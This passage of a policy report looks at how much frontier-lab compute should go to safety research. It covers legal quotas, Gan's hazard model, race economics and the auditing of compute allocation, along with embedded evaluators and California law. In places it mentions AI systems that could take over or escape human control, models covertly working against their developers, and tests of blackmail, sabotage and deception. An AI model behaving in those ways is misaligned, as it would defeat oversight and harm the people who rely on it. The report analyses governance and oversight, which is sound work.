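Bengio and colleagues admit that nobody knows whether technical work can solve these problems in time. They argue that it is worth trying because many of the problems have received little research, so more work may make progress. That is a good argument for spending well above 3%, but it weakens as the share rises and the easy projects run out. The paper doesn't show why the share should be a third rather than a fifth or a half. The figure is best read as a judgement that safety should have similar priority to capability.

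Anthropic's estimate for one week in July 2026 was 6% of R&D compute, less than a fifth of the one-third target. On the rough spending figures used earlier, a third of Anthropic's R&D compute would cost about $150 million a week, or nearly $8 billion a year. But the target covers much more work than the 6%. Bengio and colleagues include work on bias, defences against misuse and making models reliable in new situations, much of which is mixed-purpose work that Anthropic left out. A lab that used their broader definition would report a share closer to a third.

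### Minimum shares set by law

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggests that the US government require frontier developers to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research whose results they publish. That would leave at most 5% for capability research.

The proposal's percentages are shares of all compute, which makes it far stricter than the one-third target. Safety would get five sixths of the 30% that a lab could keep back from customers, or 25% of total compute. If R&D used 60% of Anthropic's total compute in July, safety research took about 3.6% of the total.

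Most of the slowdown comes from the customer minimum, which takes chips away from capability research while letting companies keep earning money from them. The AI Futures Project says this minimum would be enough to control the pace of frontier AI development, even without a safety minimum. The group would apply the full minimums at about the time AI can do all of a company's software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that fall between 2027 and 2030.

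The safety minimum would begin much lower, at about 5%. At that level, little would go wrong even if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities. Regulators would adjust the rules until the work produced safety progress without much capability progress, and only then raise the minimum to something like 25%. The group recommends piloting a minimum of 5–20% now, because the details of what companies must publish need working out in practice.

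### Objections to a quota

A quota gives a lab a reason to relabel capability projects as safety work. If 25% of compute must go to safety, a manager can describe a study of how to train more reliable coding agents as alignment research, and that description might be fair. The AI Futures Project says a regulator would struggle to separate safety research from capability research, since most research will probably serve both purposes.

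The group's answer is to require companies to publish the research they do with their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay for the chips and then hand the results to every competitor. This is clever because the regulator only has to check that the work was published, not judge its purpose. But researchers may avoid testing their ideas on the lab's newest training methods and best models if that means revealing them, and those models most need safety work. The group would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers appeal to auditors to withhold more.

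Another objection is that money and chips may not be what limits safety research. A lab with 30 good alignment researchers and a shortage of ideas can't use five times the compute well next year. It would fill the quota with weak projects, or with very expensive versions of good ones. One reply is that some safety work does need a lot of chips, and AI agents can now do much of the labour. The AI Futures Project would also let companies meet the minimum by giving compute to outside safety nonprofits, which might make better use of it. These replies are reasonable for a minimum of 5 or 10%, but much less convincing for a jump to 25% within a year or two, because people still have to choose the problems and check the answers.

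The AI Futures Project itself considers fixed shares second best, because a constant limit on capability research adds most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. The group would prefer to slow down late, when each step is more dangerous and stronger AI systems can help with alignment. It favors a cap on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by outside assessors. But estimating the probability of an event that has never happened is harder than counting chips, which is all a fixed share would require of them.

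The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, also prefers a conditional rule. It would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Companies would have a reason to move resources to customers or safety work only after crossing a threshold. People who doubt that AI will soon automate its own development can accept this more easily than a quota because, if they are right, it would require no change from companies. But safety research takes time, so a lab that starts it only after crossing a threshold may start too late.

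### Gan's model of a lab's compute

If safety research is to get more chips, someone else has to give them up. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a model to work out whether that should be the lab's customers or its capability researchers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, starts by dividing all of a lab's compute into three shares:

x + s + i = 1

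Here x is the share of the lab's compute for capability research, s the share for safety research and i (for inference) the share for customers. Gan's reference split is 50% for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. The lab's total compute, K, doubles every six months.

Capability, F, runs from 0, when AI can fully automate coding, to 1, when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It advances at the rate

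φ(F) × (xK)^ε

xK is the compute that capability researchers have. The exponent ε sets how strongly progress responds to that compute. Gan uses 1/2, so quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace. The factor φ(F) represents AI speeding up AI research, and it grows tenfold between the start and the end. With the reference split, going from start to end takes 18 months.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the danger from then on:

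hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × rate of progress] × e^(–S)

The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, which Gan defines as a permanent loss of human control over AI. It has two sources. The first is models in use, which can do harm every month, so slower progress means more months of exposure at each capability level. h(F) measures this danger. The second is training stronger models. k(F) measures the danger of each gain in capability, which is the same however long the gain takes. Knowledge, S, reduces both dangers by the same proportion, and adding about 0.69 to S halves all the hazard that follows.

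Gan assumes that half of safety learning at the reference split needs no dedicated compute, because a lab learns something from studying its deployed models. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Doubling safety from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by about 21%.

A regulator then chooses the shares that make a catastrophe least likely, within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The second limit represents competition from a rival that would overtake the lab if the delay were longer.

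### Moving five points

Suppose the regulator wants to double safety's share from 5% to 10%. The extra five points can come from either place.

| | Taken from capability research | Taken from customers |
|---|---|---|
| New split (capability, safety, customers) | 45%, 10%, 45% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| Pace of capability progress, other things equal | √0.9 ≈ 0.95, so 5% slower | Unchanged |
| Time to reach the endpoint | About 18.6 months | 18 months |
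| What customers lose before the endpoint | Better models arrive later | About 6% of the value of their service |
| Speed of safety learning | 21% faster | 21% faster |

Because ε is 1/2, the pace falls by only 5% when capability research loses 10% of its chips. The delay is less than 5% of 18 months because the lab's compute keeps growing, so the later stages happen when it has more chips.

The same formulas give a rough estimate of the delay that the AI Futures Project's minimums would cause. Cutting capability research from 50% to 5% of compute would stretch the 18 months to about 33. The group expects published safety work to help capability research as much as another 5% of compute would, which would shorten this to about 28 months. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so a delay of 10 to 15 months would erase most or all of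 the lead.

### Who should give up the chips

Taking compute for safety from capability research, rather than from customers, slows capability progress and gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each dangerous level arrives. The lab also spends longer exposed at each level, but under Gan's assumptions the extra learning outweighs this added exposure. In Gan's comparison, safety already has 14.8% of compute, the most that could come from customers at a constant rate within the 11.5% limit. At that point, a unit of safety compute taken from capability research removes 25% more hazard than a unit taken from customers.

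It can also be worse for customers. Gan assumes that capability research ends once AI reaches the endpoint, which frees half of the lab's compute. If customers can use those chips immediately, each month of delay makes them wait another month for a large improvement.

The best source of chips for extra safety work therefore depends on how much of the lab's compute customers end up with. If their share rises to 95%, taking chips from customers removes 0.084 units of hazard for each unit of service they lose, while taking them from capability research removes only 0.062. If their share stays at 45%, perhaps because the freed machines suit training but not customer work, the figure for capability research rises to 0.111, making it the better source. The two sources are equally good at 63.5%. Above that share, the chips should come from customers, and below it capability research should give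 up chips too.

The assumption that capability research stops at the endpoint may be wrong. A lab that got there before its rivals would have strong commercial reasons to continue. Few chips would then be freed to serve customers, and the situation would be closer to Gan's 45% case, which favours taking compute from capability research now.

### Why early safety research is worth more

In the model, giving safety a constant 14.8% of compute, with the increase taken from serving customers, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. The same sacrifice lowers it further if the lab makes it early. Gan's best plan with a single change of shares gives safety 26% of compute until capability is 30% of the way to the endpoint, then returns it to 5%, which lowers the chance to 52%. A twelve-stage plan that starts with more than a third of compute in safety lowers it to 51%.

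Safety knowledge gained at the start reduces nearly all of the danger still to come, while knowledge gained in the last month reduces only that month's danger. Giving up chips early also sacrifices less, because the models are weaker and customers get less out of each chip.

"Early" here refers to capability, not calendar time. Capability grows slowly at first and very fast at the end, so by Gan's formula the lab doesn't reach the three-tenths mark until about month 12 of 18. The plan therefore amounts to about a year of heavy safety spending followed by about six months at the old level.

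This doesn't directly conflict with the AI Futures Project's wish to slow down late, because Gan's result is about when to do safety research and the group's recommendation is about when to slow capability research. They do disagree about how much stronger models will help safety research. In Gan's main case, capability research becomes ten times as productive as models improve, while safety research gets no more productive. If AI made safety research more productive too, waiting would look better. Gan calculates that safety productivity would have to more than triple over the period before it could make sense for safety's share to rise relative to customers' share, and a tripling alone wouldn't be enough.

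The result also depends on measuring safety effort as a share of compute. In Gan's main case, a lab that keeps safety at 5% while its compute doubles learns no faster. If the amount of compute also mattered, later safety research would benefit from the lab's growth, which would weaken the case for starting early. The point about protecting against the remaining danger would still hold.

### Where the 75% and the 51% come from

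In Gan's main result, early safety research paid for by customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the probability starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example" while explaining how a risk cap might work. The group added that careful regulation might lower the risk to around 40%. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause at the start would cause this drop, then calculated how productive safety research must be to achieve it. The model's most important number, how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, is therefore derived from two illustrative guesses.

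The plan removes a little under half of the total hazard in every case Gan reports, with starting probabilities of catastrophe from 75% down to 5%. For someone who starts at 5%, the model gives 2.6%. Moving a moderate amount of compute to safety for a year could therefore nearly halve the danger, but this result depends on the assumed productivity. With a quarter of that productivity and everything else the same, the model starts at a 98% chance of catastrophe, and a constant safety share of 14.5% lowers it only to 97%.

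Gan also assumes in the main case that the danger ends when AI reaches the endpoint, perhaps because a very capable AI that people still control can help align its successors. Critics of the labs would dispute this assumption more than anything else in the model. If the danger continued at full strength after that point, the same 14.5% share would leave the probability of catastrophe above 99%.

### What changes the answer

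Whether compute for safety should come from capability research or from serving customers depends heavily on assumptions that nobody has measured well. If capability research takes more than 64% of a lab's compute, a small cut delays progress so little that the compute should come from research, whatever happens to the freed chips. If it takes less than 42%, the compute should come from serving customers in both cases. The answer changes in the same ways if progress responds much less or much more to compute than Gan assumes. It is even more sensitive to the value of extra service to customers. Gan assumes that returns to extra service diminish fairly quickly, and making them diminish somewhat faster or slower moves the 63.5% threshold above 100% or down to 43%, respectively.

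Gan applies the rule to Anthropic, whose registration statement implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Because that is above 64%, Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research. But the 73% includes free users, internal use and safety research itself. If those made up more than nine points, Anthropic would fall into the range where the answer depends on what customers can use. OpenAI, which put about half of its compute into R&D in 2025, was already in that range.

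Two much-debated assumptions, the starting probability of catastrophe and the length of the journey, hardly affect where the chips should come from. The starting probability doesn't change the threshold at all, and the threshold stays between about 61% and 64% whether the journey takes 9 months or 36. A pessimist and an optimist could therefore agree on the source of the chips while disagreeing completely about how many to move.

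Gan also asks how much a regulator loses by fixing the shares before knowing how safety research works. The loss is small, under 0.3 percentage points of risk, as long as safety research doesn't speed up capability research. If each unit of safety compute also advances capabilities as much as a fifth of a unit of capability compute, the loss can reach nearly 6 points, even with the 11.5% limit on lost services. Safety research causes less delay and lost service when it has such spillovers, so a regulator who knew about them would choose more of it, which is a practical reason to measure them.

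### Firms that race

The lab in Gan's model has no profit motive and does what the regulator tells it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model competing firms that make their own choices. Each firm splits limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster. Each firm puts a larger share into speed when more firms compete. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the winner.

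An invented example shows how that can be rational. Five equally matched firms are racing to build AGI, which has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each firm loses 150. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gains 100. Even the winner has an expected loss of 25. But a firm that drops out has an expected loss of 75, because the other four carry on and the risk remains. Staying in gives it a one in five chance of winning, which reduces its expected loss to 65. Every firm therefore prefers to stay in, although all of them would be better off if nobody raced.

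This is the best economic argument for a quota on every lab. A company that alone moves a third of its research budget to safety gives up some of its chance of winning, and a common minimum removes most of that penalty. Competitive pressure could also explain why executives who warn about AI keep building it. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita says firms may support regulation because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

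Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause because it expected that pausing alone would achieve little, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm convincingly commits to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down as well. OpenAI's 20% pledge gave rivals no such reason to slow down because no outsider could check it.

Limiting firms' resources doesn't always make the outcome safer in this model. More resources make a disaster more likely when there are many firms, but can make the outcome safer when there are few, because each firm spends some of them on safety. It is hard to say which case applies to the handful of labs at the frontier, and the model can't be used to decide because it gives only the direction of these effects, not measured sizes.

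Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), calls competitive underinvestment in safety a familiar mechanism and tries to measure its parts: impatience, harm to other people, and the race to be first. Competition can also increase investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells AI access to other businesses, which bear costs when the AI is unsafe. More competition among those businesses generally leads the AI company to invest more in safety. The two results are compatible because the first concerns competition between labs and the second concerns competition between their customers, who press for safety only where failures would cost them money.

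### What reducing the risk is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) considers spending by society as a whole, beginning with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's output to deal with a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of people. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

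If s is the share of income a country spends on reducing the risk, the best choice in Jones's model satisfies

s / (1 – s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first assumes a cautious effectiveness of 0.01. He sets the risk at 1% and the value of life at 180 times a year's consumption, since US agencies value an average life at about $10 million and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year. Multiplying the three gives 1.8% of GDP.

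The full calculation gives a much higher figure: 15.8% of GDP every year, without placing any value on future generations. In Jones's baseline, the chance of extinction over ten years is 1%. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. When he varied the assumptions across 10 million simulations, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% was worthwhile in 65% of the simulations, and the best amount was zero in a third.

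Even 1% of US GDP is around $290 billion a year, roughly 200 times what Anthropic's safety compute would cost at its July 2026 rate and nearly six times what OpenAI expected to spend on all its compute that year. Jones's number suggests that total spending on safety is too small, if there is anything useful to spend the money on. It can't serve as a target for any lab, and it covers much more than alignment, since he also counts the danger that someone uses AI to design a deadly virus.

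The best amount to spend depends mostly on how effective the spending is. If it were a fifth as effective as in the baseline, that amount would fall from 15.8% to nothing. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, in his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, praised the paper as bold and transparent but pointed to "huge uncertainty" about its inputs. Jones and Gan both had to assume how much danger a unit of safety work removes. Experiments such as Anthropic's on blackmail and sabotage are a start, but nobody knows how much a lower rate of misbehaviour in tests reduces the chance of catastrophe.

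Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. A 1% tax on the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026 would raise $500 million, about 67 times OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project that year. The tax would depend only on what a lab spent on chips, so the lab could not lower it by calling a capability project safety research. Grantmakers would still have to find enough good projects, and the researchers they funded would still need access to the labs' newest models.

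## Checking how a lab divides its compute

A rule that reserves a quarter of a lab's compute for safety research works only if someone outside the lab can check the figure. Counting the chips a lab uses is fairly easy, but determining which were used for safety research is much harder, and no outside auditor appears to have published that breakdown for any lab.

### Why compute is the easiest input to check

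An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, gives four reasons why governments can regulate compute more easily than other inputs. Large AI projects need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them. Suppliers can refuse to sell someone chips, but it is much harder to keep data or algorithms from them. Anyone can measure a chip's capacity in operations per second. A few companies dominate key steps in chipmaking. Researchers' time is much harder to measure than compute.

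The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says inspectors could now or soon verify the amount and allocation of compute through human audits, software records that are hard to falsify, or mechanisms in the hardware. But it describes allocation between training and inference, which are much easier to distinguish than safety and capability research. Training a model to admit its mistakes and training it to solve harder mathematics problems can use the same chips and software for the same number of hours. To tell them apart, an auditor has to look at the data and at what the researchers were trying to do.

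Chip-hours also don't measure how much a lab gained from a job. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, a model that OpenAI probably built from it with extra training in reasoning. That training probably used less than 10% of the compute of GPT-4o's first training stage. The extra training and longer reasoning before each answer raised the score on a test of difficult science questions from 48% to 77%. If an auditor puts a small amount of compute in the wrong category, that compute could therefore have a much larger effect on capability than the size of the error suggests.

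### Logging and sorting every job

On 17 November 2026, Dean and Larsen published a procedure for what they call verified compute allocation disclosures. It has four steps.

In the first, a lab logs every job that runs on its chips and the chip-hours the job used. Jobs fall into four types: research and development, serving customers, running models inside the company, and monitoring. For a research job, the lab also records the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and the data. One entry in the sample log, for a job of 96,000 chip-hours, lists the names of its program and the web data it used. If an AI agent started the job, the entry identifies that agent and any jobs or agents the job started in turn. An auditor could then trace a large experiment back through several agents to its origin.

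The lab also keeps transcripts of what customers did, except for customers whose agreements forbid it from keeping their data. For those customers, it records only details such as the model and the number of tokens.

In the second step, the lab converts its different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI systems and human reviewers then classify the jobs. Finally, the lab estimates how much compute was idle because chips were spares, out of service or not yet in use.

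Dean and Larsen count a job as capability work if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also makes models safer. The main examples are running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and using models inside the company for any of these.

Taken literally, that definition would leave very little research on the non-capability side. A study of why a model lies to users, for example, might give someone an idea for making it more accurate. Dean and Larsen use a looser test for non-capability R&D, which only has to have "minimal" effects on capability. They say that a crisp definition is hard to give, but that the exact line matters little as long as a lab can't get large capability gains from work classed as non-capability.

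This is a sensible standard for slowing AI development, but it is less useful for measuring how much alignment research a lab does, because it counts mixed-purpose work as capability work. It could also discourage mixed-purpose work. If a lab may use only 20% of its compute for capability, any compute it uses to test a more honest reward model leaves less for training a stronger model. Labs could solve the measurement problem by reporting mixed-purpose work separately, but they would still have a reason to do less of it as long as it counted towards the limit.

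### The same lab with and without pacing

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented lab. The second column shows how the lab might divide its compute if it agreed to slow down.

| Use of compute | No pacing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
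| Non-capability R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the total for capability, which falls from 66% to 20%. Customer use counts toward that total when the lab trains on the results, either directly or after rewording them.

In this example, pacing frees 46 points of compute. Of these, 32 go to serving customers, 7 to safeguard classifiers and 7 to non-capability R&D. Compute for the classifiers grows roughly in line with compute for serving customers.

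Non-capability R&D starts at 4 points out of 68 for all R&D, or about 6%, which happens to match Anthropic's estimate for a week in July. With pacing, it is 11 points out of 30, or 37%, slightly above the one-third target that Bengio and colleagues proposed. But most of that increase comes from the cut in capability R&D. Non-capability researchers have 2.75 times as much compute as before, although their share has grown about sixfold. A lab that advertised the rise from 6% to 37% would greatly overstate how much its non-capability research had grown.

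Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a stricter limit of 15%, starting in January 2027, would add a year before an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems improve their successors very quickly. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, so governments would have to use the time to set up something more durable.

### Publishing and auditing the figures

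In the third step, the lab publishes its allocation, perhaps every two weeks. It also explains its method, gives the rates it used to convert between chips, and estimates its error, including any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Finally, it describes a random sample of, say, 30 non-capability projects. A project that used ten times as much compute as another is ten times as likely to be in the sample.

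This sampling is a cheap way to catch large mistakes. If capability work made up a fraction p of the compute that a lab had labelled non-capability, the chance that at least one of 30 samples would come from it is roughly

1 – (1 – p)^30

For one report, the chance is 96% when p is 10% but only 45% when p is 2%. With p at 2%, it rises to 97% over six reports, or about three months. Frequent reports are therefore much better evidence than good results from a single week. The calculation assumes that readers would recognise capability work from its description, but they often wouldn't if the project also had a real safety purpose.

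The fourth step is an audit by an independent organisation. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), a post published a week earlier, divides the auditor's job in two. The auditor has to confirm that the compute it can see matches the lab's account, and that the lab isn't using other compute that the auditor can't see. The main weaknesses are related to these tasks, since the lab may classify work wrongly and may benefit from compute outside the company. Today's chips don't keep tamper-evident records of their own use, so auditors would have to rely heavily on the lab's records.

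Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to get around it. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure. Nobody has tested this at a frontier lab, and they say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any one detail.

An error of 6% would be a much bigger problem when checking small shares of compute than large ones. If 6% means six percentage points of total compute, a lab that reported 20% for capability might really be using 26%. On Gan's assumption that the pace of progress rises with the square root of capability compute, the lab would advance about 14% faster than its rivals thought. A pacing agreement could probably survive that. But a lab that reported 4% for non-capability R&D might be using anywhere from 0% to 10%. An audit with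 this margin of error could show that a lab had cut its capability research by two thirds, but not that it had doubled its safety research from a low base.

Some people would rather control how labs use their newest models than how they divide their chips. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic favours blocking labs from using new models internally. A related rule would let a lab use a model for AI research only once the model was a certain number of months old. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean rate compute limits as equally good or slightly better than this delay, and would ideally combine the two. A compute limit slows progress immediately, while they expect a delay on internal use to bring more of its benefits later.

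Lifland argues that to enforce a delay on internal use, an auditor has to account for all of a lab's compute and make sure none of it is running a restricted model. A rule that labs must get approval before large training runs also requires an audit of all their compute. Lifland also warns that delaying training runs without slowing other research would let unused improvements pile up, so capability might jump once training resumed.

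### What evaluators can check now

Two labs have recently given outside evaluators access to their offices, and California law requires some disclosure. None of these arrangements requires a lab to publish how it divides its compute.

| Arrangement | Division of compute | Who can redact | Penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR has seen some resource data but published no safety share | Anthropic | None announced |
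| Four assessors at OpenAI | Not part of the announced work | OpenAI | None announced |
| California's SB 53 | No duty to report it | The developer | Up to $1 million per violation |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's access as "employee-like". Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto their conclusions.

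METR can also disclose that Anthropic made redactions and say whether its own findings depended significantly on the missing information. It did both in its November assessment, and added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can tell where evidence is missing.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR reviewed internal data on training compute and headcount for the same assessment. But Anthropic dropped the part of the review that would have examined the split between safety and capability, so METR evidently had no right to insist on it.

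OpenAI's assessors have narrower jobs. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, the company named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The scopes that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes are all about the behaviour of models and the company's ability to monitor it:

- METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
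- Apollo Research is to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers.
- Goodfire is to study the inside of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Transluce can publicly report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and it can take disputes to that committee. These protections are useful, but they don't penalise OpenAI for giving Transluce false information.

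Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

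An auditor of safety compute would have to ask researchers about experiments that managers refused to fund, because a log of jobs leaves them out. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages.

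Critics also say that OpenAI has broken a promise, since Sam Altman offered "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't already on the approved list. The critics are right that the terms fall short of the promise. But changing the assessors' scope would help more than widening their access in checking how OpenAI divides its compute, because none of the four is assigned to examine that.

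### What the law requires

SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, places its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require them to disclose their safety budget or compute allocation. They can redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

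The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That amount would pay for less than 15 minutes of Anthropic's compute, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the company's spending in the third quarter of 2026.

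Dean and Larsen suggest putting allocation figures in the SB 53 framework as a starting point. The framework is an awkward place for them, because it is mostly a plan that developers must review once a year, while the figures would change every two weeks. A lab could instead promise in its framework to publish accurate figures regularly. A false figure might then count as a misleading statement about whether the lab was following its framework, though no court appears to have decided such a case.

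Dean and Larsen want the figures moved as soon as possible into documents where errors have serious consequences, such as financial disclosures. If investors sued over a misstatement, the claim could cost a lab far more than $1 million. Dean and Larsen expect this liability to make chief executives and boards check the figures carefully themselves. Those checks would help most against honest mistakes and misconduct lower down in the company, and less against executives who were willing to lie.

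California may go further with SB 27, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December 2026. The bill would limit the share of compute that the largest developers can use for frontier AI research and development. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would cover companies that spent more than $1 billion on that work in the past year and have trained at least one sufficiently large model. The limit would start on 1 April 2027. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. If the bill passes, a lab's compliance will depend on how it classifies its work, so mistakes will matter far more than they do in a voluntary blog post.

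### Trade secrets and definitions

Anthropic says it can't publicly share some information, such as compute and training information, because it is "commercially sensitive". It gave a similar reason for redacting METR's work. This worry is reasonable for training methods but weaker for a table of six percentages, from which a competitor would learn very little about how to build a model. Anthropic has already voluntarily published one such percentage.

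Frequent figures are somewhat more revealing. If capability R&D's share of compute jumped from 50% to 70% in two weeks, competitors might guess that a large training run had begun. A lab could avoid this by publishing a quarterly average and giving the auditor the detailed figures. The project descriptions should also be fairly safe to publish, since the sample would include only work with little effect on capability. Some descriptions might still reveal weaknesses in a safeguard.

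Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but not strictly necessary, as long as auditors verify how a lab divides its compute. A regulator could then enforce a limit without publishing anything, but the public would have to trust the auditors.

Different definitions are a more serious obstacle, because Anthropic and OpenAI already count different work as alignment research. Dean and Larsen's strict rule would give them a common method, but a lab whose safety researchers work mostly inside its training teams could fairly complain that the rule would give it almost no credit for them.

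The AI Futures Project has suggested a different solution for minimum safety shares. Auditors would confirm that the compute went to safety research, then estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights from that research in its best models. Regulators would adjust the minimum based on those gains. This would treat mixed-purpose work more fairly than an all-or-nothing rule, but it would require auditors to predict the value of unfinished research, which even the researchers doing it often misjudge.

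Labs could voluntarily report the compute they use for capability, mixed-purpose and safety-only research on three separate lines, without first settling how much of the mixed-purpose research counts as safety research. An auditor could check a sample of projects from each line. Critics and companies would still argue about how to count the mixed-purpose research, but they would know how much compute it used.
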